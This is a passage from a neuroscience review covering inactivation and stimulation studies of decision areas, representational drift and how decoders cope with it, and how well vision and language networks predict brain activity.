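Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is involved in directing the eyes. Two monkeys judged which way patterns moved and answered by looking at a target. Activity in LIP rose or fell gradually during the motion, faster when the motion was stronger, as if the cells were adding up evidence. The average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. By Haefner and colleagues' formula, these correspond to correlations of about 0.44 and 0.09 between a cell's firing and the decision signal. Judging by these correlations alone, LIP would seem the more likely source of the decision.

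Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol. In six sessions, silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity, measured by the slope of the curve relating their choices to motion strength, by 68.5 per cent. They would need motion about three times as strong to do equally well. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells did not cover, so the monkeys had not lost interest in the task.

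In 21 sessions, silencing LIP changed sensitivity by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias the choices. Electrodes near the injection confirmed that the cells had stopped firing. When the monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, the drug made them choose the one on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9 per cent less often. LIP may thus receive a copy of the decision from elsewhere, or it may be one of several areas that carry the same signal, any one of which is enough to guide the choice.

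Silencing other areas that carry decision signals can have clearer effects. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes muscimol injections into the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. The monkeys' choices and reaction times changed as if they needed 31.9 per cent more evidence before choosing the affected side.

### Compensation and side effects

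Another possible explanation for this result is that the rest of the brain adjusted to the loss of LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. They also placed both targets on the same side, to make the other hemisphere less useful, and found no clear impairment.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, got a different result when they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex. They used muscimol in three monkeys and chemogenetics in a fourth. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced cortex less often. This bias then faded and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the LIP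 cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session.

Katz and colleagues may have missed a temporary effect, or silenced too little of LIP to produce one. But Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing LIP mainly biased monkeys against choosing one side, with inconsistent effects on sensitivity. They point out that LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both answers, so silencing LIP in one hemisphere would not necessarily reduce sensitivity. Neither study shows that monkeys need LIP to weigh the evidence.

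Compensation can be even faster. In 2018 Fetsch and colleagues suppressed MT cells with light and found that the effect on the monkeys' choices faded within a single trial. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes an experiment in mice in which silencing the premotor cortex in one hemisphere left the selectivity of preparatory activity intact. Silencing it in both hemispheres strongly disrupted that selectivity, even after accounting for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two sides are coupled, so one could make up for the other.

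Sudden silencing can also exaggerate an area's importance, because it can disrupt a behavior even when the area does not perform the computation behind it. Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a learned skill that the animals could still perform after the same area was permanently removed. In zebra finches, silencing a song area called Nif disrupted the song, but birds with permanent lesions there recovered it within days without practice. The sudden loss of input probably disrupts activity in the areas that receive signals from the silenced one, but they recover with time.

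### Patterns the circuit never produces

Another problem is that stimulation may put the neurons into a state they never reach on their own. Suppose two neurons always fire at equal rates without stimulation, and an animal presses a lever when both exceed 25 spikes per second. If both are resting at 20 and stimulation raises only neuron 1 to 40, the animal does not press the lever, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neuron 1 plays no part. Suppose instead that another cell triggers the lever press whenever neuron 1 fires at least 10 spikes per second more than neuron 2, which never happens naturally. Stimulating neuron 1 alone then makes the animal press the lever through a route it never normally uses.

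Jazayeri and Afraz call the set of activity patterns that occur during a task the intrinsic manifold. An on-manifold push moves activity from one of these patterns to another, and an off-manifold push moves it to a pattern outside the set. In the example, on-manifold pushes change both neurons' activity by equal amounts.

When there are many neurons, a random push almost always moves activity off the manifold of natural activity. If natural activity spans d of N dimensions, on average a fraction d/N of the push's squared length lies within those d dimensions. With 1,000 neurons and 10 dimensions, that fraction is 1 per cent, so only about a tenth of the push's length lies within them.

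The columns of MT reduce this problem because they group cells with the same preferred direction. The activity of these cells tends to rise and fall together, so exciting them all at once produces something close to a natural pattern. The problem is worse in V1, where people who receive electrical stimulation report phosphenes, flashes of light unlike ordinary vision. Strong stimulation there can still make monkeys look towards the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells represent.

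Jazayeri and Afraz regard a stimulation that has no effect as much more informative if it kept activity on the manifold of natural activity patterns. The null result then suggests that the activity is a by-product of the behaviour or that the experimenter must also change other neurons. If the stimulation moved activity off the manifold, the null result could equally mean that the tool failed to produce the pattern the brain reads. If an off-manifold stimulation changes behaviour selectively and in the predicted direction, its unnatural part probably did not matter. Unselective changes are harder to interpret. In one experiment, general stimulation of the auditory cortex made rats worse at telling sounds apart, while stimulating only the cells that project to the striatum shifted their choices in the direction predicted by those cells' preferred frequencies.

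Stimulation aimed accurately along a decoded direction can still shift population activity in a different direction, because the stimulated cells excite and inhibit others. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that exciting a single cell in mouse V1 rapidly excited many of its 100 to 300 recorded neighbours. Even if stimulation reproduces natural activity in the recorded cells, activity across the whole brain can be unnatural, because unrecorded cells may not change as they usually would.

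### Choosing the cells

Two-photon stimulation can imitate natural patterns more closely than an electrode can in mouse V1, where cells preferring different orientations are mixed together and an electrode would excite all of them. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues trained mice to tell apart two orientations of striped patterns, then used holographic stimulation to excite V1 cells that preferred one of the orientations. The mice responded as if they had seen that orientation. Above a critical number of stimulated cells, activity spread to other cells with similar preferences, and the resulting population pattern resembled the one that the real stripes evoked.

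Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann (2021) applied the method to short-term memory in mice that had to remember for a few seconds whether to lick left or right. They briefly stimulated groups of fewer than ten cells in the motor cortex. This changed the activity of those cells and others coupled to them, and the change lasted for seconds after the light went off. The stimulation also biased the mice's later licks in a direction the researchers could predict from the stimulated cells' normal preferences.

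Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested a direction found by a population model. A line attractor is a line of states in population space. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, but activity pushed along the line settles at its new position. Earlier work had found a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, where position along the line tracked the intensity of aggression. Mice cannot fight with their heads fixed under a microscope, so Vinograd and colleagues had them watch other mice fight, which engages many of the same cells.

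They fitted a model to activity recorded during the fights and found a slow dimension along the line and a faster one at right angles to it. They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated the five cells that contributed most to the slow dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. In eight mice, each pulse moved the activity further along the line, and much of the change persisted until the next pulse. The effect levelled off after the third pulse. When they stimulated five cells from the fast dimension instead, activity left the line and then returned close to where it had been. If they had first moved activity along the line, it returned to the new position. Stimulating randomly chosen cells did not move activity along either dimension.

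These results are strong evidence that the hypothalamic circuit itself maintains the line attractor, since a model that only described the circuit's input would not predict where activity settles after stimulation. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* found a similar return to the line in female mice after brief optogenetic inhibition. However, stimulation did not obviously change the behaviour of the head-fixed mice in the experiment by Vinograd and colleagues, so that experiment shows that the decoded direction matters to the circuit's dynamics, but not that moving activity along it makes a mouse more aggressive.

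O'Shea and colleagues (2022) stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys with light or electric current during reaches and measured the effects on neural activity and behaviour. They used a model of how the circuit responds to separate the effects of stimulation within the low-dimensional space that activity occupies during reaching from its effects outside that space. The reaches changed only to the extent that stimulation altered activity within the space. Large changes in other directions had almost no effect on the movement, as the idea of a null space predicts.

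Newer experiments have focused on how a circuit transforms the stimulated activity. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) trained a decoder on neural responses to stripes at four orientations, then applied it to activity evoked by stimulating V1 cells that shared a preferred orientation, with nothing on the screen. The decoder could classify the evoked patterns, so stimulation reproduced at least part of the visual code. This result shows that the evoked and visual patterns were similar, but not whether stimulation affected the mouse's behavior.

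*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) found that the effect of exciting V1 cells with the same preferred orientation also depended on how many cells the researchers stimulated. In some cases the other cells produced activity like that of the stimulated group, and in others they suppressed it. Stimulating more cells along the same direction therefore does not necessarily strengthen the original effect.

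### How often do the two directions agree?

In experiments where stimulation changed behaviour selectively, the change usually matched the cells' tuning. This is evidence about the sign of v·δ, but the rest of the effective direction v remains unknown. A positive sign is also a weak test, because any push within 90 degrees of v raises D. Most experiments offered the animal only two answers, so a bias unrelated to the cells' tuning would still match it half the time.

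Stimulation can strongly affect an animal's judgements at one site but not at another with an equally clear signal. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging the direction of motion. Many MT cells are also tuned to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth. In two of the monkeys, stimulation had large effects at sites without disparity tuning and little or none at sites with strong disparity tuning. These two monkeys seem to have relied mainly on the sites without disparity tuning, although an experimenter could decode direction from both kinds.

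Recordings from people show a similar mismatch. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* describes a patient with electrodes at three face-selective sites. Stimulating one site distorted the faces he saw, but stimulating the other two, a centimetre away, did not. In monkeys, *It is not just the category* tested whether stimulating a body-selective patch would lead to more "body" answers. Stimulation changed how the monkeys classified both bodies and inanimate objects, and the effect also depended on where the answer targets were.

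Measuring the effective direction would take many different pushes. If natural activity spans ten dimensions, an experimenter needs at least ten independent pushes within them to recover the part of v that matters, and many trials of each because behaviour is noisy. O'Shea and colleagues come closest to this, but they identified a space of effective directions rather than the weights within it.

Models fitted to recordings could reduce the number of stimulations needed. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) used only activity recorded without stimulation to predict how stimulating one site would affect other neurons. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) uses a fitted network to pick the few dozen neurons whose stimulation should change a movement most. So far,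 the researchers have tried this protocol only on a simulated mouse.

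## Can one decoder keep working while neurons change their tuning?

Experimenters usually fit a decoder and test it on trials from the same day, but an animal that learns a route or a smell may need to remember it for months. The preferred axes of face cells can reverse within a few hundred milliseconds, but the reversal is the same each time a face appears. Over days and weeks, however, neurons in some areas gain, lose or change their tuning, even though the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this slower change representational drift.

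### Following the same cells for weeks

To measure drift, an experimenter has to find the same cells each day. Most studies use calcium imaging, in which a microscope films hundreds of cells at once. When a neuron fires, calcium enters it and makes a protein added to the cell glow. The experimenter matches the cells across days by their positions.

Ziv et al. (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, filmed cells in the hippocampus of four mice in ten sessions over 45 days, as the mice ran back and forth on an 84-centimetre track. About 31 per cent of the cells were active in any one session, and only 2.8 per cent were active in all ten. A cell with a place field in one session had about a 25 per cent chance of having one five days later, and about a 15 per cent chance after 30 days. When a cell had a field on both days, the field was nearly always in the same place,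 with a median shift of 3.5 centimetres compared with a median field width of 24 centimetres.

A decoder fitted to activity from 30 days earlier could still locate the mouse with a median error of at most about 13 centimetres, compared with less than 7 for a decoder fitted on the same day. However, the decoder estimated the most probable position instead of taking a weighted sum, and it used only cells that had place fields on both days, which a neuron with fixed synapses could not select in advance.

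Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed cells in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where the wall colour at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. On a given day, about 29 per cent of active cells carried information about the type of trial, but only about 2 per cent of these did so on every day the team could identify them. Similarly, in fitted encoding models, only about 7 per cent of cells kept a consistent relation to the task and the mouse's behaviour over 10 to 20 days. The mice performed almost perfectly from the first few trials of each day, so they were not relearning the task each day.

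The parietal cells mostly gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5 per cent switched to the opposite preference. A linear decoder fitted on one day stayed above chance on later days because a cell that falls silent removes evidence without adding wrong evidence, but its accuracy declined as the gap between the days grew.

The largest change was in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) tracked 379 cells in six mice for 32 days, using electrodes cemented to the skull and checking that each cell's spikes kept the same shape. They presented four or eight odours every eight days. Responses 32 days apart shared only 8 per cent of their variance, and fewer than 3 per cent of cells responded stably throughout. The accuracy of a linear classifier of responses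 in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff fell from 74 per cent on the first day to 33 per cent on the last, when chance was 25 per cent. Fitting a classifier to several earlier days did not help. The version published in *Nature* in 2021 emphasises that the odours remained distinguishable at any one time, so the information was still present in a different form.

### Drift or a change in behaviour?

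Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's behavior. Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes per second for picture A and 10 for picture B when a mouse sits still, and running adds 10 to both. If the mouse sits through the first session and runs through the second, the rates rise to 30 and 20. A decoder with its cut-off at 15 then classifies both pictures as A, although the cell's preference has not changed.

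Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, argue that changes in arousal and running have this kind of effect across the brain. They found similar drift in many areas of the mouse brain, including part of the hippocampus where cells did not respond reliably to the natural images, so drift in those cells could not have been a change in how they represented the images. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* cites recordings from freely flying bats in which variable behaviour could fully account for the apparent drift.

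Behaviour seems to explain less in the parietal data. Driscoll and colleagues found that population activity was more similar on trials where the mouse behaved more similarly, but this effect was small compared with the change over weeks. Climer and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2025, using virtual reality to set the input to several of a mouse's senses. Place cells still drifted when the environment and behaviour were highly reproducible, and variation in either did not detectably change the rate of drift. More excitable cells drifted less.

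In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited the main cells of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that sends signals towards CA1, where Ziv et al. recorded. They did this while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments, and drift in CA1 fell markedly. If drift came only from changes in the mouse's surroundings or behaviour, altering one of the circuit's inputs should not have reduced it so much. Behaviour still contributes to many measurements of drift, especially in animals that move freely, but it does not seem to be the whole cause.

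The recording method may also affect how much drift researchers see. *Persistence of neuronal representations through time and damage* notes that place cells have tended to keep their fields for days or weeks in electrode recordings but have changed a lot in calcium imaging. Imaging often misses isolated spikes, so a cell that seems to drop out may still be firing a little. Missed spikes cannot explain the drift in piriform cortex, because Schoonover and colleagues recorded spikes directly.

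### How far a random change moves a fixed readout

Most random changes in a large population have little effect on any one linear decoder. Suppose the decoder reads 100 neurons through a weight vector w of length 1, and overnight the population's average response to some condition moves a distance d in a random direction. On average, the change spreads evenly over 100 dimensions, and w is one of them, so the expected squared component along w is d²/100. The decoder's output therefore typically shifts by about d/10, and the rest of the change lies in the decoder's null space.

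But the shifts add up. If each night's change is independent of the others, the expected squared component after T nights is T × d²/100, so the typical shift grows with the square root of T. Suppose the average response starts 2 units of noise from the decoder's boundary and moves 4 units each night.

| Nights | Typical distance moved | Typical shift along the decoder | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
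| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 25 | 20 | 2 | 19% |
| 100 | 40 | 4 | 31% |

A fixed decoder keeps working longer when the code is redundant. With 400 neurons that each carry as much signal as before, the average response starts 4 units from the boundary instead of 2. The shift along the decoder is still 0.4 units a night, because each neuron drifts by the same amount and the independent changes partly cancel in the weighted sum. After 25 nights the average error is about 4 per cent instead of 19. As with noise, the benefit disappears if all the neurons drift together along the coding direction.

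Driscoll and colleagues use this geometry to explain why their fixed decoder kept working as well as it did, without assuming that the circuit has a special mechanism to keep drift harmless.

### A readout that keeps learning

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) used recordings from four of the same mice to test how much of the drift was harmless to decoding. They fitted linear decoders for the mouse's position, speed and heading. Within one day, the decoders worked fairly well, with an average position error of 47 centimetres in a maze 4.5 metres long, compared with about 1.5 metres for chance. Decoders fitted on one day did worse on other days, and their error grew with the number of days in between.

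A single decoder fitted to all the days together, which spanned one to two weeks, did better. To see why, suppose four cells all prefer left turns. On day 1, cells 1 and 2 each fire at 20 for a left turn while cells 3 and 4 are silent, and by day 10 the pairs have swapped roles. A decoder fitted on day 1 gives weight only to cells 1 and 2, so it fails on day 10. A decoder fitted to both days can use the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄, which is 40 for a left turn on either day. It is less accurate on each day than a decoder fitted to that day alone, because the two silent cells still add noise to the sum. The real multi-day decoders were also slightly but significantly less accurate than decoders fitted to each day.

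Rule and colleagues compared the recordings with simulated random drift that degraded single-day decoders at the same rate. The multi-day decoder did substantially better on the real data, so the drift was not purely random. In three of the four mice, simulated drift restricted to between 14 and 26 dimensions reproduced the decoder's performance. But the real drift was not confined to the null space, so a fixed readout would eventually fail. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the drift's average alignment with the directions that encoded the mouse's progress through the maze was 0.15. Random drift would rarely exceed about half that value.

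Rule and colleagues then let the weights change. Changes of about 12 to 25 per cent per session were enough to bring accuracy close to that of decoders fitted afresh each day. They also tried a simple learning rule that a synapse could plausibly follow. After each estimate, the weight of neuron i changes by

Δwᵢ = η × (true value − estimate) × rᵢ,

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the true value is 20, cell 1 fires at 20 with a weight of 1, and cell 2 is silent with a weight of 0. Then cell 1 falls to 10 and cell 2 rises to 10. The estimate drops to 10, an error of 10. With η = 0.005, each weight rises by 0.005 × 10 × 10 = 0.5, and the new weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give 20 again. The rule does not need to know which cell drifted, because every active cell shares the correction.

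With this rule, weight changes of about 10 per cent a day kept the decoder about as accurate as the one fitted to all the days. Keeping up with the simulated random drift would have taken changes of 93 per cent a day. Larger populations needed smaller changes, and when the researchers pooled 1,238 cells from different mice, the required change levelled off below 4 per cent a day.

The learning rule needs the true value, which in this analysis came from the computer that ran the maze. A neuron downstream of parietal cortex doesn't have that record. Rule and colleagues suggest that it might receive error signals from mismatches between the brain's internal estimates and the outside world, or between one area's predictions and another's activity. Driscoll and colleagues make the testable prediction that an association an animal never practises should fade if its readout goes a long time without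 an update.

The way tuning drifts may make it easier for a downstream neuron to keep decoding the population. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in parietal and visual cortex does not fit a random walk of many small, normally distributed steps. Abrupt jumps in a few cells can produce the same total change. If 99 cells indicate a left turn and one that used to match them now indicates a right turn, the simplest explanation is that the one cell has changed. They show that an adaptive readout can use this kind of inference to stay more stable.

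### Realigning activity in motor cortex

In motor cortex, researchers have found stability in the activity of the population rather than of single cells. In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that repeated the same reaching task for up to two years. The set of recorded neurons changed steadily over that time, and a fixed decoder of their firing rates became much less accurate. But the few dominant patterns of shared activity remained similar, and after aligning these patterns across days, the researchers could decode the movements reliably over the whole period.

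*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* describes how such an alignment works. Principal component analysis first reduces each session's firing rates to ten numbers at each moment. Canonical correlation analysis then finds a weighted sum of one session's numbers and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across matching moments of the task. It finds further pairs of sums the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

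A two-number example shows what the alignment does. Suppose that on day 1 a rightward reach produces (1, 0) and an upward reach produces (0, 1). On day 100, with different neurons on the electrodes, the same reaches produce (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A decoder that takes the first number as rightward speed now outputs 0 for the rightward reach and −1, meaning leftward movement, for the upward reach. Replacing (x, y) with (y, −x) restores the day 1 patterns, so the old decoder works again.

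The paper applies this alignment to pairs of monkeys, so it can match activity from neurons that share only their location in the brain and the movement they accompany. *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* reports a similar match between mice as they struggled or stayed immobile under threat. Models fitted to one mouse predicted another's behaviour after alignment, but not when the researchers replaced the fitted rotation with a random one.

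Electrodes can shift by a few thousandths of a millimetre and pick up different cells, so a change in the recorded neurons does not show that any one neuron's tuning has drifted. The experimenter's alignment is also equivalent to changing the decoder. In the example, applying the old decoder to the rotated activity is the same as using a new decoder that reads y instead of x. A downstream area would therefore still fail unless its synaptic weights changed in an equivalent way.

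### Keeping an interface working

Engineers face the same problem, since an interface has to work every day even though the signals its electrodes pick up change. The usual solution is recalibration, in which the user attempts a set of known movements and the engineer refits the decoder. This takes time and interrupts the user. Degenhart and colleagues (2020) instead realigned low-dimensional activity while monkeys controlled a cursor, without using information about where the monkeys were trying to move it. This restored good control after severe, abrupt changes in the recorded signals, and in some cases worked better than ordinary recalibration.

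In another approach, Fan and colleagues (2023) used a language model to correct the text decoded from a person's attempted handwriting, then refitted the decoder to the corrected sentences. Accuracy stayed at about 94 per cent over 403 days, without pauses for recalibration. This is a working version of the learning readout that Rule and colleagues propose, and it gets its error signal from the regularities of English.

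The decoder can also stay fixed while the brain adapts. In 2009 Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena recorded the same motor cortex neurons in monkeys from day to day and kept the decoder constant. As the monkeys became proficient, the neurons settled into a stable pattern of activity, which the animals could readily recall. Small changes to the set of neurons or to the decoder disrupted control. A fixed decoder with constant feedback may therefore help keep a code stable, although tuning in motor cortex seems more stable to begin with.

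### Tuning or relations?

How long neurons keep their tuning depends on the brain area, what the animal perceives and its past experience. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) reviews work in which responses in mouse visual cortex stayed stable for weeks to moving stripes but changed considerably to natural films. Schoonover and colleagues found that responses to odours a mouse smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day in population space, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted as fast as the rest.

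When neurons change their tuning, the relations between population activity patterns may stay the same. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier evidence that drift within a region is consistent with a rotation of the population code, which moves every pattern but preserves the distances and angles between them. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a model of how this could happen, in which noisy learning moves a network among many equally good solutions that are rotated versions of one another. A downstream area could then follow the drift by learning one rotation instead of relearning every pattern. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* finds a hippocampal code for space in the pattern of which cells fire together, although the cells' place fields are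 unstable from day to day.

Piriform cortex does not seem to preserve these relations. Schoonover and colleagues measured how similar the responses to each pair of odours were on each day. The pattern of similarities changed more as the interval between days increased, until it differed between days nearly as much as it would with shuffled odour labels. The odours were chemically very different, and responses to a set of similar odours might have kept their relations to one another.

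Mice that had received a shock with one odour kept trying to escape from it throughout the experiment, even though the piriform response to that odour drifted as fast as the responses to neutral ones. Schoonover and colleagues therefore question whether piriform cortex is where the brain identifies odours. The olfactory bulb, which sends signals to piriform cortex and other areas, is another candidate for that role. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that the bulb's cells had relatively stable responses to odours for months.

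## Do trained networks arrange information as brains do?

No unit in an artificial network corresponds to a particular neuron, so comparing a network with a brain poses the same problem as aligning motor cortex recordings made months apart. Researchers usually solve it with a linear map. They show both systems the same stimuli, fit each neuron's or voxel's responses with a weighted sum of the network's units, and measure how well the sum predicts responses to new stimuli. This is an encoding model whose features come from the network.

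### Predicting visual cortex

In 2014 Charles Cadieu, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that the newest image-recognition networks could support object categorisation about as well as recorded sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex did. Networks that supported categorisation better also predicted the responses of individual IT sites better. In related work that year, Yamins and colleagues used a network's top layer to explain nearly half of the variance in IT responses that was not due to noise. They had trained the network to categorise objects, without fitting its internal features to neural data. The results suggested that further improvements in recognition would produce better models of IT.

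Image networks that classified objects more accurately also tended to predict neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better, but only up to a point. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that networks had become worse at predicting IT as their accuracy on a standard set of photographs rose. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf then tested more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. Larger networks kept getting closer to primate behaviour, but their match to neural responses in the visual system levelled off.

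*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. Networks with different architectures, training data and objectives scored about equally well. The best ones predicted a person's voxels at least as well as another person's scans did. A network can do better than another person's scans partly because its activations contain no scanner noise. These scores therefore no longer distinguish the leading networks.

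Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a network layer must reproduce a brain area's pattern of similarity to several areas. Suppose one person's V4 matches another person's V1, V4 and face area with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Network layer A scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.4 on the same three areas, and layer B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Both layers match V4 equally well, but only A reproduces the pattern across areas, with a correlation of almost 1 compared with about −0.2 for B. In the real data these patterns were very consistent across people, yet even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high score may make a network a useful predictor but does not show that it computes as visual cortex does.

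### Learning several tasks

A prediction score also doesn't show whether a network arranges variables in the transferable format that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys. In 2023 Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi studied how that format could arise. They gave networks inputs that mixed the underlying variables nonlinearly, so a decoder trained on some conditions would transfer poorly to others. Training the networks on several classification tasks that depended on those variables produced abstract representations, on which such decoders transferred well. The same happened when the networks learned from rewards.

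A calculation suggests why. Suppose five independent variables have bell-shaped distributions, and the yes-or-no answer to each task depends on the sign of a different weighted sum of them. A linear function of the variables can capture at most 2/π, about 64 per cent, of the variance in each answer. Over many random tasks, this linear part fills only five directions in the space of answers, with about 13 per cent of the variance in each. Most of the rest is spread thinly over many other directions. A network that learns the strongest directions first will therefore acquire something close to one direction per variable. A single task requires only one direction, so training on it does not push the network to separate the five variables.

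The activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output, affects how a trained network arranges information. In 2024 Matteo Alleman, Jack Lindsey and Stefano Fusi compared two common choices in networks with one hidden layer. The tanh function levels off at both a positive and a negative limit, while the rectified linear function (ReLU) sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh networks tended to reflect the structure of their target outputs, while ReLU networks kept more of the structure of their inputs.

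The difference comes from how the units learn. A ReLU unit that is silent for an input does not learn from it, so units come to specialise in different regions of the input space. One might signal shape only for red stimuli and another only for blue ones. The shifts for shape would then be at right angles, as in the first section's example, and a decoder trained on red stimuli would fail on blue ones. Tanh networks therefore separate the variables more cleanly than ReLU networks when the answers vary along only a few dimensions. The theory by Yang and colleagues also predicts that alignment depends more on the inputs in ReLU networks.

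Training on several tasks may thus plausibly have produced the monkeys' geometry, but it doesn't guarantee it. Neurons' firing rates cannot fall below zero, like the outputs of ReLU units, but they also have a ceiling, like the outputs of tanh units, so we can't tell from the theory alone which result to expect in cortex.

### Predicting the brain from a language model

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers give the model the same text that a person reads or hears. They take the activations of one layer as a list x for each word or sentence and fit weights w to the response y of each voxel or electrode. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, choose the weights that minimise

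Σ (y − w·x)² + α|w|²,

where the sum runs over the training stimuli and α sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a layer can have thousands of units, while each person in their data saw only 720 to 1,080 stimuli in each scanning session. They fit the weights on 80 per cent of the stimuli and correlate the predicted and measured responses on the rest. Many researchers call this correlation a brain score. Only the last step is linear, since the model computes x from the text through many nonlinear layers.

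Ryskina and colleagues used brain scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, each presented in a sentence, with a picture, and in a cloud of related words. Some voxels responded strongly to the same concepts in all three formats. The 15 models they tested predicted responses better in regions where voxels were more consistent across formats, even where the response to language was weak. This suggests that the models and the brain share some information about meaning, beyond the form of sentences.

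Building on results like these, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that brains and language models have converged on the same format, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents sound, grammar and meaning together. One study they describe used electrodes in people's brains to record activity during about 100 hours of conversation. The internal states of a speech-recognition model predicted that activity far better than lists of phonemes and parts of speech did. Nastase and colleagues state that a linear encoding model cannot, by itself, show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. Their article is a perspective on existing findings, so the strength of its case depends on the encoding studies it cites.

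Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how much of a model's activation space these predictions require. Their data were electrode recordings from people who heard a podcast or watched a film, and brain scans of people who listened to stories. They used reduced-rank regression, the method Semedo and colleagues applied to V1 and V2, to look for the few directions in the model's space that best predict all the voxels or electrodes together.

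Between 1 and 3 per cent of the model's dimensions were enough to recover the full prediction, or 16 to 48 directions for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 units per layer. The average in the podcast data was 20. Principal component analysis usually needed hundreds of dimensions to do as well, so the directions in which a model's activity varies most are not the ones that best predict the brain.

Directions found in some participants also predicted brain activity in a participant left out of the analysis, after Paris and Finn fitted new weights from those directions to that person's brain. The directions transferred less well between datasets and depended on the recording method. Paris and Finn measured which properties of the words were easier to read from the brain-predictive directions than from the same number of principal components. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.70 between the two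 electrode datasets, but at about −0.1 between either electrode dataset and the scans.

The brain's own code for language may use more than this small number of directions. Paris and Finn point out that coarse recordings may contain too little signal to reveal the others, or that the models may lack part of what the brain represents.

Unlike larger vision models, larger language models still tend to predict the brain better, as Paris and Finn found. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that early layers match early brain responses to a word and deeper layers match later ones. This match in timing improved with model size across eight models of the same family. In another model, it improved with more preceding text, up to 1,000 words.

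### How much of a brain score comes from language?

Much of the excitement about brain scores goes back to a 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better had higher scores, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained models scored surprisingly well.

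Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings and found leakage between the training and test sets. The 2021 study had split the sentences at random, so two sentences from the same passage could end up in different sets. Responses close together in time resemble each other, so a model can score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar activations.

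To test this, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained only this similarity over time and no language. With random train-test splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, as it had to by design, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above the baseline's.

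They then compared GPT-2 XL with simple features on the stricter splits. The features were the position of a word or sentence, the number of words presented, and, for one dataset, static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context.

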